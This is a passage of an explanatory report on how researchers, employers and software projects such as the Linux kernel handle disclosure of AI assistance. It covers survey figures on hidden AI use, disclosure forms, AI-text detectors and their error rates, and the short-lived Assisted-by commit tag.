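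The rules can therefore give opposite answers. In the first case below, a model suggests a hypothesis, and the author tests it and writes the paper alone. In the second, the author does all the research, and a model rewrites several finished paragraphs without changing their meaning.

| Rule | The model suggests the hypothesis | The model rewrites the paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Resnik and Hosseini | Mandatory if it affects the conclusions, optional if it was only brainstorming | Optional if it counts as editing |
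| ACL's 2023 policy | Acknowledge the model | No disclosure |
| LessWrong | No label | Label the paragraphs |
| Draft global standard | Disclose if it shaped the author's judgment | Usually no disclosure |

LessWrong's rule suits a forum where people want to know who wrote what they are reading. Readers who have to rely on a report's conclusion will usually learn more from a rule that covers AI use in the research.

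### What computer scientists want to know

Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 research tasks, from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always disclose). Participants rated each task three times, first with no mention of human involvement, then with high involvement, and finally with low involvement. High involvement meant that the author supplied most of the contribution and initiative and closely checked the output. Low involvement meant that the model supplied most of the contribution and the author checked loosely.

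The average rating was 2.95, close to "sometimes." Generating synthetic data (artificial data that stand in for real observations) ranked highest, followed by developing theories and proposing hypotheses. Proposing a title or keywords ranked lowest, just below suggesting a structure for the paper and formatting references.

| Task given to the model | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Generate synthetic data | 4.02 |
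| Propose new hypotheses | 3.54 |
| Translate a paper | 3.31 |
| Clean and reformat data | 3.24 |
| Create or change scientific figures | 3.00 |
| Create or edit code | 2.96 |
| Transcribe recordings | 2.93 |
| Find relevant literature | 2.46 |

Translation and data cleaning can introduce errors that are hard to see, even though both may seem like clerical work. A translated sentence can read well but differ in meaning from the original, and a cleaning program can delete unusual values that matter. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that existing rules don't clearly cover either task.

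Human involvement changed the ratings in every phase of research. Compared with a question that didn't mention human involvement, low involvement raised ratings by 0.49 points on average and high involvement lowered them by 0.44. In data analysis, low involvement had the larger effect, perhaps because participants worried about errors that nobody would catch. In generating ideas and designing research, high involvement had the larger effect, perhaps because participants cared less about the model if the author remained in charge.

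Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that conferences make disclosure mandatory for tasks rated at least 3.5, recommended for those from 2.5 up to 3.5, and optional for the rest. Small changes in the ratings would move some tasks to a different group. Proposing hypotheses is only 0.04 points above the mandatory cutoff, and editing a paper for readability is at most 0.04 points below the recommended one. The lists also don't account for human involvement, although the average rating differed by almost a full point between the least and most involvement. Conferences could start from these lists, but a statement should still explain how much the author did.

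The participants were also young, with an average age under 27, and about half had less than a year's experience reviewing papers. The researchers recruited them through professional networks and mailing lists, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Researchers in other fields, or managers who receive reports, might rank the tasks differently.

### Acknowledging, describing, quoting and citing

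A writer can mention a model in four ways, and each tells the reader something different.

*Acknowledging* a model means noting its help, usually at the end of the work. An acknowledgment such as "Claude suggested clearer wording for the summary" doesn't give readers a reason to believe anything in the summary.

Describing a model in a methods section explains how it produced part of the result. If a model sorted 400 customer comments by topic, readers need to know the model's version, its instructions and how someone checked the sorting. The ICMJE asks authors to put writing help in the acknowledgments, but to describe a model's role in collecting data, analyzing them or making figures under methods.

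*Quoting* a model means reproducing its exact words in quotation marks or a marked block. This is useful when the wording matters, for example when a report criticizes a chatbot's advice to customers.

Citing a model identifies the tool that a researcher used. Some astronomers surveyed in *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing* (2026) wanted journals to require this for AI tools, as for any other software. Such a citation doesn't support factual claims in the tool's output, just as citing a spreadsheet program doesn't show that the sales figures in it are right.

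When an AI system carries out research on its own, Resnik and colleagues would have researchers disclose it in the methods section, as they would an electron microscope. They want researchers to give the system's name, model, version and training data, and to state exactly what it did, such as designing or running an experiment. The training data will often be hard to report, because outside researchers may not be able to find out what a commercial model was trained on.

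Weaver and colleagues compare describing AI use throughout an article with disclosing it in a separate statement. A description in the methods section puts the model's work in context, but readers may have to search the article to find every use. A separate statement is easy to find and compare, but it can encourage authors to satisfy a rule without explaining much. It also singles out AI, which may add to the stigma of using it.

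The AI statement in Mohapatra and Pruthi's own paper mentions only Claude Code, which helped write software for the study. The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to find and classify thousands of disclosure statements, and they describe this carefully in their methods section. Someone who read only the statement would miss the model's largest contribution to the results. A sentence in the statement pointing to the methods section would prevent this.

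*Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes that authors tell journal editors about all AI use, but tell readers only as much as the risk to the scientific content requires. An author who used a model to correct English could then tell the editor without adding a public label. A workplace could similarly record AI use in a project file and tell clients about it when it affects the advice.

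### Why a model's answer is weak support for a fact

Suppose a model's output states that a supplier's factory passed a safety inspection in May. Citing the model in a report would only show where the author read the claim. The model didn't inspect the factory, and it may have confused two companies or invented the inspection.

A reader who follows the citation can't easily check whether this happened, because the model may answer differently or no longer be available. A published inspection certificate, by contrast, has an issuer, a date and fixed contents.

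The author should use the model's answer as a lead. If it names a source, the author has to open that source, confirm that it supports the claim, and check that it is recent and reliable enough for the purpose. This applies even when the model gives a link, because a real page may not support the claim. For a claim about an inspection, the report then cites the certificate. If no source turns up, the author can leave the claim out or write that the inspection is unconfirmed.

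The ICMJE's recommendations likewise rule out citing AI-generated material as a primary source. Even after you find and read the certificate, you may still have reason to disclose the model. If you used it to choose which suppliers to investigate, the list could omit the best one even if every citation is sound.

Sometimes the exchange with the model is the evidence. A consumer group might report that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine, or a researcher might claim that a model gives different career advice to men and women. No outside source can replace the model's output here, because the claim is about what the model produced. The report should give:

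- the company, model and version
- the date of the exchange
- the exact prompt, with any earlier messages or settings that could have affected the answer
- the full answer, in an appendix or at a lasting link
- the number of attempts, if the claim is about how often the model responds in a certain way

Anyone who wants to test a claim about a model's fault needs to know the model version, the prompt and how often the fault appeared. A newer version may have corrected the fault, and a small change to the prompt may avoid it. One transcript can show that a model gave a dangerous answer once, but not that it usually does.

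The two best-known style guides have different rules for citing AI output. In American Psychological Association (APA) style, writers list the company that made the model as the author in the reference list and describe the prompt in their text. They can put long answers in an appendix. The 2024 edition of *The Chicago Manual of Style* treats a chatbot conversation more like a personal communication. Writers identify it in the text or a note, and include it in a bibliography only if readers can open a public link to it.

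This note would work for the medicine example: "ChatGPT 5.2 (OpenAI), response to 'How much of this can I give a six-year-old?', 9 March 2026, full conversation in Appendix B." A writer can rearrange it to suit either style. The appendix is especially useful here because readers can't tell what "this" refers to without the earlier messages.

### What the reporting formats ask for

Several researchers have designed disclosure forms that authors can fill in instead of writing their own statement from scratch. The earliest of the main ones is the Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) framework, which Kari Weaver published in 2024. An AID statement names the tool and its version, then describes what the tool did in each part of the project where it was used, under headings such as conceptualization, methodology, information collection, data analysis, visualization and writing.

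According to Mirończuk, the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy (GAIDeT) groups the specific tasks that people hand over to AI under broader ones and indicates how much human oversight each requires. Its sample wording places responsibility for the final manuscript "entirely with the authors" and none with the tools.

DAISY, the form Ahmetoglu and colleagues built, lists six activities: brainstorming, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, and language editing. For each, the author rates AI use as none, low, medium or high and can add a note. Other fields cover the tools and versions, the data the author gave them, any safeguards, how people reviewed the output, and the authors' responsibility for the content. The form then generates a statement that the author can edit.

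The researchers tested DAISY with 31 academic authors, who each wrote a disclosure statement about one of their own papers before using the form. The researchers scored each statement on six elements: the tool, its version, where in the paper the authors used it, why they used it, how much they used it, and whether they took responsibility. Statements written without the form included 1.9 of the six on average, and edited DAISY statements included 4.2. The largest gains were in stating where and how much the authors had used AI and who was responsible.

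One author first wrote that ChatGPT had helped with grammar. After filling in the form, the author reported that ChatGPT had also drafted or rewritten some text and helped make several figures and tables. The first statement would have misled readers about the model's role. The form may have reminded the author of these other uses or made it clearer that they counted.

Some of the improvement in the test could have come from making a second attempt, since everyone wrote their own statement first. The researchers measured only whether elements were present, not whether they were true. DAISY had no category for literature searches, though three statements mentioned them. One participant warned that reviewers might misread words such as "few." Authors can avoid this by giving a number or naming the section.

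Mohapatra and Pruthi built their template from the details that more than half of their participants wanted. A writer using it lists the mandatory tasks for which they used AI, those for which they didn't and those that don't apply. They then add recommended tasks and, if they wish, optional ones. Finally, they explain how people reviewed the AI's work and take responsibility for the final content.

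The template has no field for the model's name because fewer than half of the participants wanted one. Leaving the name out may be reasonable when a model polishes prose. But when a model generates data or analyzes results, an author should add its name and version, because another researcher needs them to repeat the work.

It does require a list of mandatory tasks for which the authors did not use AI, although participants considered this kind of detail the least necessary. There is still a case for including it. Weaver and colleagues point out that when an article has no AI statement, the authors may have used no AI, used it in minor ways, chosen not to disclose it or never thought about it. They are considering requiring every author to include a statement, even if only to report no significant use.

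The Microsoft study by Choudhuri and colleagues proposes a summary for work that coworkers pass to one another. It would name the accountable person and explain what AI contributed, who checked what, which questions remain, and what the recipient should do next. It would also mark the work as exploratory, awaiting expert review or ready to use. An AI system could draft the summary from the history of the work, and the sender would confirm and complete it.

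| Field | DAISY | Mohapatra and Pruthi's template | Microsoft handoff summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Name and version | No field | No field |
| Task | Six activities, with notes | Tasks from three lists | What AI contributed |
| Extent | None to high for each activity | No field | No separate field |
| Data given to the tool | Data and safeguards | No field | No field |
| Checks | How people reviewed the output | How people reviewed the output | What someone checked, and who |
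| Open doubts | No field | No field | Unresolved questions |
| Responsibility | The authors | The authors | A particular person |
| Next step | No field | No field | What the recipient should do |

The two academic forms have no place for open doubts, perhaps because research articles are finished products. The Microsoft summary suits colleagues better because they often exchange unfinished work, although the researchers proposed it without testing it. A research report for a client or manager needs something from both kinds of form, because its readers want to know how the authors reached the result and may have to act on it before every question is answered.

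### Rewriting "We used ChatGPT"

Suppose two employees at a company that sells water filters write a report on why customers return them. They have 412 written comments. ChatGPT sorted the comments by topic and drafted one section of the report. The authors could disclose this by writing "We used ChatGPT," but that would leave the reader to guess what it did. A more useful statement would be:

> In March 2026, we used ChatGPT 5.2 to sort all 412 customer comments into nine topics we had chosen, and to draft section 3. Ana Reis read 80 of the comments, picked at random, and corrected the six where she disagreed with the model's choice. Nobody has checked the other 332, so the counts for the smaller topics may be wrong. João Lima rewrote section 3 and compared its figures with our spreadsheet. Ana Reis is responsible for the report and will answer questions about it.

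The first sentence gives the *task* and its *extent*. It shows that the model sorted every comment, but the authors chose which kinds of complaint to look for. It also identifies the section the model drafted, which is more informative than calling the whole report "AI-assisted."

The *checks* are specific enough for a reader to judge. Weaver and colleagues' sample wordings range from a general assurance that the authors reviewed all AI-generated content to accounts of who compared which results with which data. The general assurance could mean a quick glance or a week's work. Some researchers would find the detailed version too burdensome, and it would be excessive for a corrected typo. Here it takes two sentences, and the authors already have the information they need to write them.

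The *open doubts* follow from the check. Six errors in 80 is 7.5%, and the same rate among the other 332 comments would mean about 25 more errors. Because the sample was small, anything from about 12 to 51 is plausible. That many errors wouldn't matter much to a topic with 150 comments, but could change the ranking of two topics with ten each. A manager who plans to redesign a part because 11 people complained about it knows to read those 11 comments first.

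Finally, the statement names a *responsible person*, so that a colleague with a question knows whom to ask. The common journal wording, "The authors take full responsibility," doesn't identify that person. Ana can take this role only if she understands the analysis and João's section well enough to answer, or can get the answer from him.

If ChatGPT had only suggested clearer wording for the summary, one sentence would be enough: "ChatGPT suggested changes to the wording of the summary, and we checked that they didn't change its meaning." Many publishers wouldn't require even that.

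It helps to write the statement before finishing the report. If Ana finds she has no checks to describe, she still has time to read some of the comments.

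## Do people follow disclosure rules, and can anyone check?

Many people who use AI at work sometimes don't say so, and very few research papers published between 2023 and early 2025 mentioned AI help with writing. Neither fact shows how often people break disclosure rules, because many people had no rule to follow or used AI in ways their rule exempted. Nobody has a reliable way to check. Authors can misreport what they did, detectors analyze only the wording, and penalties for obvious mistakes don't reach undisclosed AI work that looks sound.

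### Where the 57% figure comes from

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). The survey took place between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*) and included more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

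The researchers asked employees who used AI how often they had engaged in a list of behaviors at work. The two about openness were avoiding revealing their use of AI tools and presenting AI-generated content as their own. The researchers combined these two and reported that 57% of employees admitted to using AI in "non-transparent ways."

Every answer except "never" counted, including "rarely." On that basis, 55% admitted to one of the two behaviors and 61% to the other. The 57% is probably a rough average of the two, because the share who had done at least one must be at least 61%. Counting only people who answered "sometimes" or more often would reduce the shares to 39% and 42%.

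The questions also didn't cover whether anyone expected disclosure. Only about two in five employees said their workplace had a policy on generative AI, which means many of the 57% had no rule to break. Employees could truthfully admit to presenting AI content as their own whether they checked every line of a memo they drafted with a model or forwarded a model's analysis without reading it. Participants answered anonymously, but Gillespie and colleagues think some still played down their behavior to look better.

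The finding can sound worse than it is. The report's detailed section joins the two behaviors with "or," so someone who once left AI out of a conversation would count. Its summary uses "and," as if the same employees did both. Redelinghuys (2026), in *Why your employees are lying about using AI*, also uses "and," and adds that these employees "actively conceal it."

The survey gives employers some reason to doubt that bans work. Where employers had banned generative AI, 67% of employees reported breaches such as uploading company information to public tools, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Part of this gap is unavoidable because employees can't break a policy that doesn't exist, and some employers may have imposed a ban because staff were already taking risks.

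### Why later surveys give different figures

Deloitte questioned 25,000 British workers in May and June 2026. *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (Bloomberg, in Claims Journal, 2026) reports that 63% had used AI at work and almost one in ten had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers* reports from the same survey that almost a third used generative AI without their employer's knowledge. This share can be much larger than the share using banned or unwelcome tools because an employer may be unaware of AI use that it would have allowed.

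Other surveys differ even more. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned tools. HRreview's *Most workers ‘hide their AI use as training gap widens’* describes a survey of 2,000 British employees by Cornerstone, which sells learning software, and its *UK workers ‘hide AI use and fear its social implications’* covers a poll of more than 1,500 people.

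| Source | Who the share refers to | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRreview, on Cornerstone | British employees who use AI at least weekly | Not always disclosing it | 81% |
| Udinmwen | Office workers | Secretly using banned tools | 66% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI, in 47 countries | Ever avoiding revealing it, or ever presenting its output as their own | 57% |
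| HRreview, on the poll | British workers aged 16 to 75 | Not telling bosses or senior colleagues | One third |
| Telecompaper, on Deloitte | British workers | Using AI without the employer knowing | Almost one third |
| Claims Journal, on Deloitte | British workers | Using a tool the employer has banned or would disapprove of | Almost one in ten |

The 81% is so high partly because "not always" includes someone who discloses AI use nine times out of ten. The figure also excludes people who use AI less than once a week. The choice of group can change a figure considerably. TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’* reports that nearly a third of AI users hide their use from their employers. If 63% of workers use AI, that is only about a fifth of all workers.

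The surveys also cover different things that employees hide. Using a banned tool puts the employer's data at risk, while not mentioning an approved tool may mislead the person who receives the work, and an employee can do either without the other. Only the question about presenting AI content as one's own comes close to measuring what a client or colleague would want to know, though it doesn't cover what the recipient believed.

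The reasons people gave for not disclosing AI use fit the research on the disclosure penalty. About one in four people in the British poll thought coworkers would question their ability if they admitted to using AI. Employment Hero, which sells employment software, surveyed 5,454 workers in four countries in spring 2026, and 52% of Gen Z respondents said that using AI for part of their job felt like cheating. Deloitte's survey also found that half of AI users had received no formal guidance or training.

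Employers can observe some AI use. Cyberhaven, a company that tracks how data moves through its clients' systems, found that a third of employees accessed AI through personal accounts. But such tracking doesn't cover employees' own phones. Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer quoted by Claims Journal, says employers often lack evidence for this reason, and that it can be unclear whether someone used a chatbot to complete a task or just to learn about a subject.

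A few cases involving AI use have ended in dismissal. Gloucestershire Police dismissed a member of staff who broke its AI rules and used personal accounts to get around blocked sites. In another case, an employer told a tribunal that it had dismissed a man for relying on AI-generated writing, but he argued that it had dismissed him for complaining about how it handled data.

### What happened when journals asked for disclosure

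Published papers are easier to check than office work, because anyone can search them for a disclosure statement. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the rules of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. About 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI. Of those, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

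The researchers then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

To estimate how many authors might have had something to disclose, He and Bu compared the adjectives in papers with those typical of human and model-generated text. This method estimates how much AI-generated text a large group of papers contains, but it can't identify which papers contain it. For early 2025, the estimate was about 40 times the disclosure rate, and He and Bu conclude that only one in 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use disclosed it.

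The share of authors who broke a rule may be lower than 39 in 40. The method can't distinguish a model that polished sentences from one that wrote them, and many journals don't require authors to disclose basic editing. The search covered only methods sections and acknowledgments, but some journals ask for the statement just before the references, in a cover letter or in the submission system. The researchers also didn't know when each policy took effect, so some papers may be older than the rule they appear to break. These problems could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it, because so few authors disclosed AI use.

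The policies may have had little effect. About two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy. Since about 70% of journals had one, this is close to what we would expect if policies made no difference. The comparison is rough because there were only 76 papers and some journals publish far more than others.

AI-generated text also increased equally fast in journals with and without policies. This is weaker evidence of failure than the paper's title suggests, because nearly all of the policies asked authors to disclose AI use, not to avoid it. He and Bu say that preventing AI use is neither practical nor necessary, and that the slow rise in disclosure may mean policies are persuading some authors.

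### Higher rates and copied statements in computer science

Disclosure was far more common at two recent computer science conferences. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi examined 13,867 disclosure statements. These statements appeared in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference, and 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

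These rates are not directly comparable with 0.1%. They come from a later period and a field that builds the tools, and they cover every kind of AI use, not just writing. The conferences also made the question harder to overlook. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI use, and EMNLP let them disclose it in the submission checklist. A journal that wants more disclosure could start by putting the question on its submission form.

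More statements didn't necessarily mean more useful ones. In the survey described in the previous section, 71% of computer scientists wanted authors to state that they took responsibility for the work, but only 2% of EMNLP statements and 23% of ICLR statements did. Some authors may have thought this too obvious to write down, since they are responsible for their papers anyway. Almost half of the ICLR statements listed tasks for which the authors had *not* used AI, the detail that survey participants considered least necessary.

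Authors mostly disclosed the uses that readers worry about least. Editing appeared in 96.5% of ICLR and 81.4% of EMNLP statements. Only 2.1% and 2.5%, respectively, mentioned generating synthetic data, which participants had ranked as the most important use to disclose. Far more authors probably need help with their English than need synthetic data, though some may be hiding that they generated it.

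One statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It said that a model had refined the language and had no part in the ideas, methods or experiments, and that the authors took full responsibility. Overlapping authorship didn't explain the repetition. Mohapatra and Pruthi ran the statement through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged it as AI-generated.

The statement contains everything most readers want and may be true of many of the 95 papers, but a reader can't tell which authors thought about what they had done and which pasted in a paragraph to satisfy the conference. Standard forms and sample wording help people remember what to include, but they carry the same risk. A question that requires a specific answer, such as who checked which table, is harder to answer with someone else's text.

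### Relying on what people report

The simplest way to enforce a disclosure rule is to ask people to follow it. The first version of the EA Forum's policy did this by requiring authors to disclose text that a model had written. The moderators replaced that version on July 3, 2026, because people had made two opposite mistakes.

Some LessWrong authors disclosed more than the rule required, adding statements to posts they had written themselves or had used a model only to research. One user thought the standard warning was scaring people into disclosing every use, and disliked having to read about copyediting at the top of so many posts. Others disclosed too little by publishing low-effort AI posts that opened with an assurance that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text. This was harder to spot than over-disclosure, and the moderators had distrusted such assurances from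 the start.

The rule may also have affected how people wrote. A commenter worried that a notice at the top would make readers prejudge a post, and that some authors would work in a worse way to avoid the notice. The moderator who wrote the policy replied that it was partly meant to make AI slightly less appealing for final drafts, and that this would rarely make posts worse. A rule with this purpose gives authors a reason to understate their AI use.

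Under the EA Forum's new policy, authors no longer have to disclose AI use. The forum scans each post with Pangram and may label it "Partly AI-written," "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written." The moderators chose broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and set them so that some posts with a little AI text would get no label. Comments and short posts called "quick takes" don't get labels, though the moderators would still like people to disclose AI use in them.

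Authors can save a draft to see which label it will get, and can ask the moderators to reconsider. The preview lets them object to a mistaken label before anyone else sees it, but it also lets a dishonest author keep changing words until the label disappears.

### What detectors can and can't tell

A detector examines only the finished wording, so it can't show whether the author checked the facts, whether the ideas came from a model, or whether the rule allowed what the author did. On the EA Forum, someone who has a model translate a careful argument may get the strongest label. Such a label suits readers who want a person's own voice, but a client who needs to know whether an analysis is sound would learn little from it.

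Detectors also make mistakes about the wording. The forum's moderators had been using Pangram privately to settle cases and called it "remarkably accurate," but their announcement gives no error rate. They rarely know for certain who wrote a post, so they could overlook some of Pangram's mistakes.

He and Bu compared their estimates with results from ZeroGPT, an online AI detector, for 30 abstracts a month. The two sets of results correlated only moderately, at 0.66 where 1 is perfect. They suspect that ZeroGPT flags mainly text with strong signs of AI writing and misses lighter use. They also warn that their methods may misclassify formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, as a model's writing.

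When most people have done nothing wrong, even a small error rate can make a large share of accusations false. Suppose a detector catches 90% of model-written reports and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If a model wrote 100 of a company's 1,000 reports, the detector flags 90 of them and nine that people wrote, so about one accusation in eleven is false. If a model wrote only ten, the same detector flags nine of them and about ten that people wrote, so more than half of the accusations are false.

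The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of tests. If each report has a 1% chance of being falsely flagged and the errors are independent, an employee who writes 100 reports without AI has a 63% chance of getting at least one false flag. In practice, someone whose natural style resembles a model's could be flagged repeatedly, and a manager might take the repetition as proof of AI use.

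Writers who know about detectors may change how they write. Mirończuk cites Hu's warning about a "style tax", in which people simplify their grammar and flatten their prose so that nobody mistakes it for a model's. He also cites concerns that detectors wrongly flag writers whose first language isn't English. These writers may have the most to gain from a model's help with language, so detectors can cause trouble for them whether or not they use a model.

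Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that a disclosure made before the accusation can help an author in such a dispute, because it already records what the model did. It would not help someone who truthfully reported no AI use. That person would need drafts or other evidence of how they wrote the work, which Hu considers a better basis for judgment than a score.

Low disclosure rates alone may not justify using detectors. In *The Scientist*, Bradford quotes a critic, Glynn, who doesn't think He and Bu's findings justify detection software. Glynn wants publishers to remove vague exemptions, such as the one for "light editing", and to retract papers with clear improper AI use more quickly. Removing the exemption would make the rule easier to understand, but it would probably also lead to many more disclosures of trivial changes, such as comma edits, like the needless notices on the EA Forum.

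### Punishing visible carelessness

An organization can also punish people for obvious failures to check a text, without determining who wrote it. In May 2026, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, adopted a one-year ban for authors whose submissions show such failures.

Typical signs of AI use include a reference to a paper that doesn't exist and a chatbot's reply left in the middle of a paragraph. Anyone can confirm these without a detector. The author can't explain away an invented reference as natural writing style, and it makes little difference whether the author or a model invented it. Deloitte Australia's refund also followed the discovery of false references, and the client would have had grounds for complaint even if a consultant had made them up.

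This approach is fairer to people who write with a model's help and check the result, because they have nothing to fear from it. It also more directly targets the complaint Microsoft employees raised most often, that colleagues send work they haven't read.

But this kind of penalty catches only carelessness that leaves a visible trace. An author can delete any leftover chatbot replies and check that every reference exists without reading any of them. A market analysis can cite only real sources and still leave out the main competitor. As models invent fewer references, the penalty will catch fewer people, even if people check their work no more than before. If ten people sign a paper with one invented reference, someone has to decide whether to punish all of them or only the person who added it.

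The penalty also does nothing to enforce disclosure. An author who uses a model for the whole paper without saying so will never face a ban for carelessness if they remove every mistake. That is acceptable to people who think competent authors owe no disclosure, but readers who want to know whose words they are reading still have to rely on the author's honesty or on a detector.

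## How do software projects handle AI-assisted contributions?

Most software projects with written rules on AI accept code that a model helped write. More of them require a person to review the code and take responsibility for it than require contributors to disclose AI help. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, introduced a standard tag for disclosing AI help in April 2026 and had removed it by November.

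### How a change enters a shared codebase

Linux is open source, which means that anyone can read its code and propose changes. The project's maintainers decide what to accept. In most open-source projects, a change goes through four steps:

1. A contributor edits a copy of the code and saves the edits as a *commit*, with a message explaining them.
2. The contributor asks the project to include the commit, usually through a *pull request* on a site such as GitHub.
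3. Other developers *review* the change by reading the code, running tests and asking questions.
4. A maintainer *merges* the change into the shared code or rejects it.

Kernel developers email their changes to a mailing list as *patches*. Someone who sends several patches together usually adds a cover letter. Each patch's commit message stays in the project's history permanently, but the cover letter normally doesn't.

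A patch, like a tailored job proposal, used to take enough effort to write that it was a useful signal. Robles and German (2026) argue in *You can contribute if you* that maintainers could take it as a sign that the change was probably worth reading and that a newcomer might be worth teaching. Models have weakened that signal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*, one reviewer stepped down because poor AI patches wasted so much time.

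### Who signs for a kernel patch

The Linux kernel's policy on AI first appeared in version 7.0. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) traces it to a meeting of maintainers in late 2025, where the developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written position. The maintainers agreed on three points: a person must be responsible for every patch, purely machine-generated submissions are unwelcome, and contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to document these points but did not commit to enforcing them.

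The legal part of the policy relies on a rule that predates language models. Everyone who submits a patch must certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. They do this by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name, so there is a record of who vouched for the code if it later turns out to belong to someone else's employer.

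The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a Signed-off-by line, because only a person can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, ensure that it complies with the license, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. Reviewing the code doesn't fully establish where it came from, since a contributor can read every line without recognizing one that the model reproduced from someone else's program.

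In Linux 7.0, contributors also had to add an "Assisted-by" line when a model had helped. The line included the AI tool, the model version and any specialized code analysis programs used, but not what the model had done. The documentation gave the example "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". Coccinelle and sparse are programs that look for patterns and errors in code. Contributors didn't list ordinary tools such as text editors.

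The November 2026 version of *AI Coding Assistants* no longer contains the tag. It still refers contributors to a companion document in the Linux kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which asks them to disclose any tool that produced a meaningful amount of a patch. They can name the tool, include the prompts, identify which parts of the patch it affected and describe how they tested the patch. The guidelines cover functions written by a chatbot, files generated by a model and cleaned up by a person, and commit messages written or translated by a model. They exempt spelling corrections, simple autocompletion, renaming and reformatting.

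Linux contributors no longer need a tag to disclose AI help, but the project still asks for the information. The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) therefore overstates the change.

### What a commit message proves

Here is an invented commit message that follows the current documentation:

```
sensors: report an error when a probe is unplugged

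The driver reports 0 degrees when a probe is unplugged, so the
fans slow down in a hot machine. Return an error instead.

A language model found this bug and drafted the fix. I reproduced the bug and tested the fix on one board, but not on older boards.

Fixes: 3f9c1a7be204 ("sensors: add driver for two-wire probes")
Signed-off-by: Mira Holm <email address>
```

| Part | What it records | What it doesn't prove |
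|---|---|---|
| Title and first paragraph | An explanation of the bug and the fix | That the explanation is right, or that Holm wrote it |
| Second paragraph | What the model did and what Holm tested | That she ran the tests, or understands why the fix works |
| Fixes | The earlier commit that introduced the bug | That the new code repairs it |
| Signed-off-by | Holm's certification that she may submit the code, and her name | That she wrote the code or understands it |

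Under the old rule, Holm would have added a line naming the model. That line would have been less informative to a reviewer than her second paragraph, because it would not have mentioned the older boards. Under the guidelines, the commit message should mention a tool that found the bug. Other details about AI use can go in the cover letter.

The guidelines require contributors to be able "to defend everything you submit" and not to submit work they can't defend, but nothing in the message proves that Holm understands the patch. Maintainers can ask for a fuller explanation if they have doubts. They can also demand more tests, give the patch a lower priority or reject it.

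The current documentation also requires AI assistants that look for bugs to try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix, check that it works and state plainly what they could not test. Unlike a tag, these steps give maintainers something to check. The assistants must never send anything to the project themselves.

### Why the tag lasted only a few months

Supporters of the tag wanted to know which patches needed a different kind of review. In July, Jeff Layton proposed dropping it in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026). Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, objected that the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas. Another developer valued it as a way to start a conversation about AI use and to point people who misbehaved to the rules.

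Others couldn't learn much from the tag. David Hildenbrand, a kernel developer, complained in the same discussion that he had no idea whether contributors had used a model if they left the tag out, and no idea how they had used it if they included one. The tag looked the same whether a model had written the whole patch from one request or a contributor had carefully checked every line. One participant used such cases to ask how much help should require a tag.

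Developers also disagreed about naming the model. Christian Brauner, whose patch Corbet (2026) circulated in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, wanted to shorten the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" because he thought model names gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little useful information. Theodore Ts'o pointed out that some developers use unreleased models whose names aren't public. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which leaves out the brand but describes the help. At least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before accepting patches.

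The project couldn't enforce the rule either. In March, *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst* (2026) proposed a warning that leaving out the tag might impede a patch's acceptance. But one maintainer explained that contributors can deny using a model, and that even obvious signs of one aren't proof.

By October, Levin himself was proposing to remove the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits counted for Linux 7.3 had the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others ignored it. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the tag.

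A missing tag was weak evidence that a contributor had not used a model. Suppose contributors had used a model for half of all commits and tagged one in five of those, which would produce the 10% tagging rate. Of every 100 commits, 10 would have a tag, and 40 of the other 90 would also involve a model. A reviewer who saw no tag could lower the estimated chance of AI use only from 50% to 44%.

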